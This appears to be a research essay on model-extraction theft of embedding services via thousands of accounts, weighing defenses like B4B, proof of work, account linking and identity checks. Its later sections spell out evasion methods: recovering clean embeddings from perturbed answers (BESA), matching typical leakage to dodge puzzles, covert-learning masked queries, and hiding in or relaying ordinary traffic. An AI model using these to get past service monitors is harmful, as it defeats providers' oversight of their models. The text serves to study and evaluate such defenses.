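The scheme uses a verifiable delay function whose input combines the account's key with a random number published at the start of the period. In the paper's tests with a two-second deadline, each core kept exactly one account active.

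If a service demanded ten seconds of such work every hour, the processor time would cost less than a cent per account per month. The bigger obstacle would be that all the accounts share the same deadline. An attacker with 24,000 accounts and processors seven times as fast as an honest customer's would need about 3,400 cores at the same moment every hour. Renting them would cost roughly $660 a month if the cloud company bills for at least a minute each time. An attacker with a few hundred accounts would need only a few dozen cores, so the deadline would be even less of an obstacle.

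A monthly fee serves the same purpose more simply, with *A* equal to 1. Maleki and colleagues avoid fees because they need a payment system, tie identities to financial accounts and don't limit how many accounts a rich attacker can run at once. The first two objections matter little for an embedding service, which already bills its customers. A fee of 5 dollars a month would add 930 dollars to the cost of the theft with 186 accounts, more than all its other costs together.

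With the fee, a student would also pay $60 a year to embed a few cents' worth of notes. If the service credited the fee toward queries, customers who spend more than $5 would pay nothing extra. An attacker would still waste about $4.50 per account, since embedding 50,000 short texts costs only 50 cents.

### Copying through thousands of accounts

The documented cases of copying through many accounts concern chat models, where the practice is usually called distillation, meaning training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's February 2026 report on 24,000 fraudulent accounts attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. The laboratories bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any accounts that Anthropic bans. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the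 laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Later campaigns were larger. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a June 2026 letter to two US senators. In it, Anthropic said people linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million conversations between April 22 and June 5. That is about 26 conversations per account per day, which looks like ordinary use.

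Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the eight months up to August. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. These figures overlap with those in the June letter, so adding them together would double-count some exchanges. At the peak, accounts averaged up to about 860 exchanges a day each, so these attackers did not always keep each account's traffic low. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, puts the total for all five campaigns in Anthropic's report at nearly 200 million exchanges.

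These accusations come from a company with a commercial interest in the matter, but the US government has made similar ones. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a February 2026 memo to members of the House of Representatives, according to dearhueman, which cites CNN. Google's statements seem to be less specific. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working together against such copying through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to the Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026). Only Anthropic appears to have published how many accounts were involved.

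The sign-up and payment methods used in these campaigns should also work for embeddings, because the resellers' networks already exist and companies such as OpenAI and Google sell both chat models and embeddings. The attackers also had far more accounts than anyone has tried against B4B, which has been tested with at most six.

Anthropic describes huge volumes of repetitive prompts concentrated in a few areas, because the laboratories wanted particular skills such as coding, whereas a thief copying an encoder wants varied queries. Keeping the volume per account low would also be a bigger problem for him than for the laboratories. If he spread Tamber and colleagues' 8.7 million texts over 24,000 accounts, each would send about 360, too few to work out a rotation of 3,072 numbers exactly. Per-user transformations therefore push a thief toward fewer, busier accounts, which are easier to notice.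 If 400 shared queries per account were enough, 24,000 accounts with the February campaigns' average of 670 exchanges would still give him about 6.5 million different texts.

### Linking the accounts

If the service knew which accounts belonged together, it could combine their bucket tables and treat them as one customer, so the thief would gain nothing by splitting queries among them. Anthropic has linked accounts through IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and timing. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, sent identical, synchronized patterns of traffic, and the metadata of some requests pointed to individual researchers.

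Sharing resources, such as one payment card across fifty accounts, makes the accounts cheaper but also gives the service evidence that they belong together. To avoid leaving this evidence, a thief has to buy separate resources, which raises his cost to the higher figure in Maleki and colleagues' formula.

An attacker can also hide behind other people. The three agencies report that some intermediaries automatically obscure information about their users, and that Chinese companies use a gray market of resellers known as transfer stations. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news story, also mentions the use of stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys. Checks at sign-up cannot catch a stolen key because it belongs to a real customer with an established history.

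If the service misses even a few links between a thief's accounts, the puzzles become much shorter. In the example at the start of this section, one account with a gap of 1,000 gets a puzzle that takes 1,760 seconds. If the service sorts the thief's ten accounts into two groups of five and fails to connect the groups, each group has a gap of 500, and the two puzzles take 84 seconds in total, which is 95% less.

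Wrongly linking accounts harms honest customers. Two honest companies that each cover a different 30% of the buckets get noise of 0.0002 under the SimSiam settings. If the service links them because they use the same office network or cloud provider, their combined coverage is 60% and the noise rises to 0.03. Linking a third company that covers another 30% would take the group past 80%, where the noise ruins the embeddings for all three.

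Social networks have worked on similar problems for longer. In *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) review methods that detect fake accounts at registration, soon afterwards, or after long activity. They favor methods based on who is connected to whom, because a fake account can invent its profile but cannot force real users to accept its requests. Customers of an embedding service don't connect with one another, so the service lacks this evidence. The difficulties they describe still apply: companies rarely know for certain which accounts are fake, fakes may be a small minority, and privacy rules limit the use of account data.

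To align the outputs of two accounts, an attacker sends the same inputs through both. The service can look for this overlap, a kind of evidence that social networks lack. It would store an eight-byte fingerprint of every input, or 400 kilobytes for an account with 50,000 queries. Two unrelated companies would rarely send hundreds of identical texts.

There are exceptions, such as two developers who test the encoder on the same public benchmark or index the same encyclopedia. A thief could also choose his shared queries from such popular collections, or change a word or a few pixels in each copy. These edits would make the embeddings differ slightly, which would add a little noise when he fits the map.

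Fingerprints also reduce privacy. Anyone who holds them can check whether a customer has embedded a particular sentence, and can recover short texts such as names by testing likely ones. A hospital or law firm that asks the service to delete its inputs might not accept a permanent list of their fingerprints.

### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks address the problem more directly, because a company that has to show its registration papers cannot easily pose as fifty companies. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, which it says attackers exploited most often. The three agencies also advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

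But an identity check only establishes who a customer is, and a thief may be a real company. The Taiwanese report cites a *Financial Times* story from July 2026 in which OpenAI and Google confirmed that they provide AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. These sales were legal. Any of those subsidiaries would pass an identity check, and so would a reseller that lets others use its account.

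Identity checks also keep honest people out. Anyone who lacks the right documents, or whose country's documents the provider does not accept, loses access, and a student or hobbyist may not want to send a passport just to try out a search program. The provider would also hold proof of identity alongside each person's submitted texts, which would make a data leak much worse.

A service could limit the damage by requiring documents only from accounts that want more than, say, 2,500 queries. Most people trying out the service would never reach that limit. A thief without documents could not work out a 3,072-dimensional rotation exactly with so few queries. If an approximation from running the same 400 queries on every account were good enough, the thief would need about 4,140 accounts to collect 8.7 million texts, which would cost about $1,100 at 27 cents per sign-up. That is nearly four times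 the cost of the original theft, but it takes far fewer accounts than the campaigns against Claude used.

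## Do the defenses hold against an attacker who knows them?

In most of the tests so far, the thief behaves as if the service had no defense. He trains on every answer, however noisy, and keeps paying for queries after the answers have stopped being useful. A real thief can read the paper describing the defense, rebuild it on a freely available encoder and practice there without querying the service. Security engineers therefore usually assume that an attacker knows the design and lacks only the secret keys. For B4B, these are the random planes, each account's transformation and the constants of the cost function.

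A defense's own designers usually devise the informed attack used to test it. If that attack fails, a more determined attacker may still succeed. Results from outsiders trying to break a defense are better evidence, but few outsiders have tested these three this way.

### Attackers who know about the puzzles

In the proof-of-work scheme, an account gets harder puzzles the further its total privacy cost is from a typical customer's. Dziedzic and colleagues tested two attackers who know this and try to keep their privacy cost low.

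EntropyRev has no access to the privacy cost, so it estimates the cost from entropy, a measure of how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes. It sends the pictures with the lowest entropy, which are the ones the classifier is most certain about. These pictures had a lower privacy cost than randomly chosen ones, but in most cases the copy was also less accurate, presumably because easy pictures provide little information about the boundaries between classes.

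The WorstCase attacker knows the exact privacy cost of every picture and has pictures like the training data. Choosing the ones with the lowest privacy cost barely reduced its total, because the costs of such pictures differ little. Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that this attacker cannot get around the defense.

The conclusion is true but not very reassuring, because an attacker with such images doesn't need to evade the defense. As MixMatch showed, the attacker already does no more proof of work than an ordinary user.

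Both attackers also try to minimize their total leakage. A thief would do better to match the typical total, because the difficulty of the proof of work depends on the absolute gap between an account's total and the typical one. On CIFAR10, a thief who sends pictures from another dataset leaks an average of 3.29 per query, compared with 2.79 for an ordinary user. If about 15% of his queries were pictures that leak almost nothing, his average would fall to 2.79, the gap would stay near zero, and his bill would rise by less than a fifth.

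Dziedzic and colleagues also consider a service that returns class probabilities, from which a thief could estimate how much work each query requires. They argue that this doesn't help him because he can make the estimate only after doing the work. That holds for his first queries, but he can then train a model on those answers to predict how much work later queries will require.

### Recovering clean embeddings

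BESA, the attack by Ren and colleagues, targets services that alter their outputs. The thief prepares for it without sending the service a single query:

1. He trains his own encoders on public data, 128 by default, with varied architectures and training methods.
2. He applies each perturbation he can think of to their outputs, which gives him pairs of clean and perturbed vectors.
3. For each perturbation, he trains one classifier to recognize it and one network to turn perturbed vectors back into clean ones.
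4. During the theft, he runs each answer through the classifiers. If one of them is confident, he passes the answer through the matching recovery network and trains the surrogate on the result.

Ren and colleagues tested three perturbations, alone and in pairs: keeping only the largest numbers in the embedding, rounding, and adding Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.2. Classifiers recognized them with over 99% accuracy according to the paper's introduction and over 98% according to its results, with slightly lower figures for CIFAR10 and house numbers. Two of the three can be spotted without a classifier, since rounding leaves fewer digits and keeping only the largest numbers leaves zeros.

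The table shows the accuracy of copies made with Liu and colleagues' attack, which reuses each stored embedding for altered versions of the same image. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Noise | Noise, with recovery | Noise and largest numbers only | The same, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 83.59% | 97.17% | 82.01% | 92.29% |
| Clothing | 83.98% | 95.46% | 77.63% | 91.05% |
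| CIFAR10 | 62.33% | 78.59% | 61.86% | 77.05% |
| House numbers | 62.45% | 68.82% | 61.37% | 67.19% |
| ImageNette | 68.11% | 75.66% | 64.08% | 71.82% |

The paper's largest gain from recovery was on handwritten digits, where it raised the copy's score by 24.63 points, from 71.24% to 95.87%. In that test, the service both rounded and added noise, and the thief used the simplest of three stealing methods.

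The thief keeps some of the gain even without having seen the service's perturbation. Recovery networks trained only on rounding and on keeping the largest numbers raised the accuracy of a copy made from noisy embeddings from 78.28% to 85.45% on handwritten digits and from 60.66% to 71.24% on CIFAR10.

Ren and colleagues' tables give no scores for a copy of an undefended encoder, so it is unclear how much of the damage the recovery step repairs. Before recovery, the same attack under the same noise scores 83.59% on handwritten digits in one table and 78.28% in another. In the test with unseen noise, the scores for house numbers (59.87%) and ImageNette (66.17%) are each repeated to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error. The overall finding is still believable because recovery improves the scores with all three stealing methods and on all five datasets.

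An attacker needs little compute to prepare. Training a recovery network took between four and nine hours on two gaming graphics cards, and the attacker can reuse the network against other encoders.

### Would recovery work on noise that grows?

Ren and colleagues did not test BESA against B4B. They class B4B as a detection method, meaning one that decides whether a stream of queries is malicious, and treat perturbation as a separate category. B4B belongs in both categories because it adds noise when coverage is high. Ren and colleagues argue that BESA still works against detectors that return perturbed answers instead of refusing service. This is in effect a claim about B4B's cost function, and it needs to be checked against how fast B4B's noise rises.

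Suppose the clean embeddings vary along some direction with standard deviation τ, and the service adds noise with standard deviation σ. If both are normally distributed, the best possible estimate from one answer recovers this share of the variation:

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

No recovery network can do better, however well the thief trains it. For example, for a direction with τ = 0.063 under the SimSiam settings, the share is 99% when an account has covered half the buckets, 80% at 60% coverage, 11% at 70% and 0.4% at 80%. A recovery network therefore has little to repair at half coverage, and by 70% it can no longer recover much.

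Ren and colleagues' noise, with σ of about 0.45, corresponds to roughly 75% coverage on this curve, if the two encoders' embeddings are of similar size. BESA might therefore work well for answers near that point. But a recovery method that tolerates *r* times as much noise extends the thief's useful coverage only by

$$\Delta c=\beta\,\frac{\ln r}{\ln(\alpha/\lambda)}$$

With the SimSiam settings, doubling the tolerance gives the attacker 4 more percentage points of coverage, and raising it tenfold gives 13. Coverage rises slowly at that point, so those 13 points could still allow tens of thousands more ImageNet queries.

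The thief has another advantage that BESA doesn't use. Under the cost function, the first answers are nearly clean, so he can learn from them what clean embeddings look like in his own account. These answers already include the account's secret transformation, which a network trained on other encoders would probably struggle to handle. He can also weight his training data. One answer with σ = 0.1 is as informative as the average of 100 answers to the same input with σ = 1, so a sensible thief would give the late answers almost no weight to keep their noise from degrading the copy.

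Theoretical results for classifiers support the same conclusion. *QUEEN* (2024), a defense that perturbs a classifier's predictions, includes a proof that no recovery function can bring the perturbed predictions closer than a minimum distance to the originals. It also proves a relationship between the copied model's error and the number of sensitive queries that the service answered without perturbation. B4B's steep noise curve similarly limits accurate answers, but separately for each account.

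### The attack on B4B

*I Can Still Steal Your Encoder* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), presented at a Chinese computer-vision conference in October 2025, appears to describe the only published attack on all of B4B. According to its abstract, the attack gets around B4B's coverage estimation, noise and transformations, and the stolen encoder performs almost as well as the original.

The abstract doesn't give accuracies, query budgets, encoders or the assumption that fails in each part. The attack may well split queries over several accounts, discard the noisiest answers and use shared queries to align the accounts, but this can't be confirmed from the abstract.

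The claim about the copy's quality is harder to reconcile with earlier results. In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, an attacker who made 100,000 ImageNet queries to an undefended encoder got a copy that scored 68.1% on CIFAR10, compared with 90.41% for the original. An attack that only neutralized B4B in that set-up would reach about 68%. To come close to the original, Xiao and colleagues must have used a better stealing method, many more queries, or smaller encoders that are easier to copy. Liu and colleagues' copy of an undefended CIFAR10 encoder, for instance, scored within two points of the original. How much of the result comes from defeating B4B depends on the stealing method, the number of queries and the encoders used.

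Dubiński and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and no repaired version of B4B seems to have come out in 2026. Two of them, Boenisch and Dziedzic, also co-wrote ADAGE, which combines coverage tracking, growing penalties and per-user transformations as B4B does. Against attackers with several accounts, Xu and colleagues also suggest measures outside the model, such as having a trusted third party verify each customer's identity or charging for accounts. Other work on encoders still focuses on proving theft afterwards. *ArmSSL* (2026), for example, proposes a watermark meant to survive an adversary's attempts to remove it.

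### What a monitor cannot learn from queries

B4B and the other monitors assume that a thief's queries look different from a customer's. Cryptographers have asked whether a thief can hide this difference. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) studies a learner who queries an unknown function while an observer sees every query and answer. It constructs algorithms that let the learner work out the function while the observer learns nothing beyond what he could learn from some random examples.

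The method hides each query under a mask. For example, a function might add the first and third digits of a four-digit string of zeros and ones, and return 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. The learner wants the function's answer for 1000 but does not know which digits it adds.

1. He asks for the answers to two random strings, 1100 and 0111. Both answers are 1.
2. He adds the strings digit by digit, ignoring carries, and gets 1011. For functions of this kind, the answer to a sum is the sum of the answers, so the answer to 1011 must be 0.
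3. He flips a digit at random, here the second, which turns the mask into 1111.
4. He adds the mask to 1000 and sends the result, 0111. The answer is 1.
5. He subtracts the mask's answer, 0, and concludes that the answer for 1000 is 1.

Without the flipped digit, the observer could notice that the last query is a combination of earlier ones plus something interesting. But a flip that hits one of the secret digits gives the learner the wrong answer, so he has to repeat the process and look at all the results together. With strings of realistic length, masked queries look random to any efficient observer if Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) is hard. LPN is the problem of finding the secret digits of such a function from random examples when some of the answers are wrong. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve it.

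Canetti and Karchmer extend the method to decision trees of moderate size. They note that it would get past monitors that services use against theft, such as those of Kesarwani and colleagues and of Juuti and colleagues.

A theorem from 2023 builds on this to cover every defense that detects theft by analyzing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defense should let honest clients use the model freely and catch thieves before they have copied it. For models that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute (one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), no efficient monitor can do both unless LPN is much easier than cryptographers believe. The attack in the proof works against any such monitor, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the monitor works or adjust to its reactions.

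This strong result does not carry over directly to encoders, because they return thousands of numbers and the theorem concerns functions with a yes-or-no answer. The masked queries also look like random strings of digits, which hides them only if honest customers send random strings too. Random pixels would stand out among photographs. The 2023 work extends the method to inputs whose digits are independent but not evenly balanced, for functions that depend on only a few digits, but neighboring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. The theorem covers detection and does not apply to the proof of work a service requires or how it transforms its answers. It does matter for penalties that depend on detection, because a service that cannot tell two accounts apart has to penalize both or neither.

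An attacker hardly needs covert learning to copy an encoder. Covert learning is for functions that are hard to learn from random examples. Encoders are not hard to learn this way, since Tamber and colleagues copied OpenAI's from ordinary search queries and passages.

### Hiding in ordinary traffic

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) measured how well a thief can hide among real customers of chat models. The data were real messages to a chatbot, grouped into accounts by network address. In each week, Khilar replaced some accounts with 50 that were secretly working together, each sending about as many messages as an ordinary account. The best detector looks for accounts that deviate from ordinary traffic in the same direction, regardless of how unusual any one account is.

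Khilar also trained a small language model on the answers each campaign would have collected and tested it on school math problems. Before this training, the model could solve 3.5% of them. The table gives the share of weeks in which the detector caught each campaign and the model's gain from 3,000 queries. The detector raised false alarms in 1.9% of weeks.

| What the accounts send | Weeks caught | Gain |
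|---|---|---|
| math exercises from a dataset | 100% | 10.4 points |
| half exercises, half ordinary messages | 57% | 7.6 points |
| ordinary messages, chosen so that half are about math | 4% | 2.2 points |

The campaigns that escaped every detector gained at least 58% less than the detectable one. Khilar calls query monitoring "a filter, not a wall". An attacker who increased his traffic slowly during the weeks used to set the monitor's alarm threshold cut detection from 98% to 32%. A company that set β from its own customers' recent coverage would be vulnerable to the same method. When colluding accounts made up 2.5% of the total or less, no detector was both sensitive and free of frequent false alarms. In the main tests they made up 14% to 50%, far more than a real service would see.

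Hiding theft among ordinary queries would probably work better against an encoder than against a chat model. Khilar's hidden campaigns gained little because ordinary chat messages contain little useful math, so the camouflage messages were mostly wasted. Someone copying an encoder wants embeddings of ordinary text on every subject, so they can also train on the embeddings of the camouflage text.

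Khilar proves a limit on detection when the thief's camouflage is perfect. If a group of honest accounts that behaves exactly like the thief's appears in a share π of weeks, and the monitor raises a false alarm in at most a share α of weeks, then the monitor catches the thief in at most α/π of the weeks he is active. If α is 1% and such a group appears in one week out of ten, the limit is 10%. An embedding service with several large search customers has honest accounts that send broad data every week, so π is close to 1. A monitor that rarely flagged those customers would then rarely catch a thief who sent the same kind of text.

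An attacker can relay requests from real customers instead of imitating them. Anthropic found one operation that forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic's models in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. Khilar did not simulate such relays and considers them the most important open case. A reseller of embeddings could do the same and keep a copy of every vector, while its customers supplied the varied texts and paid for the queries.
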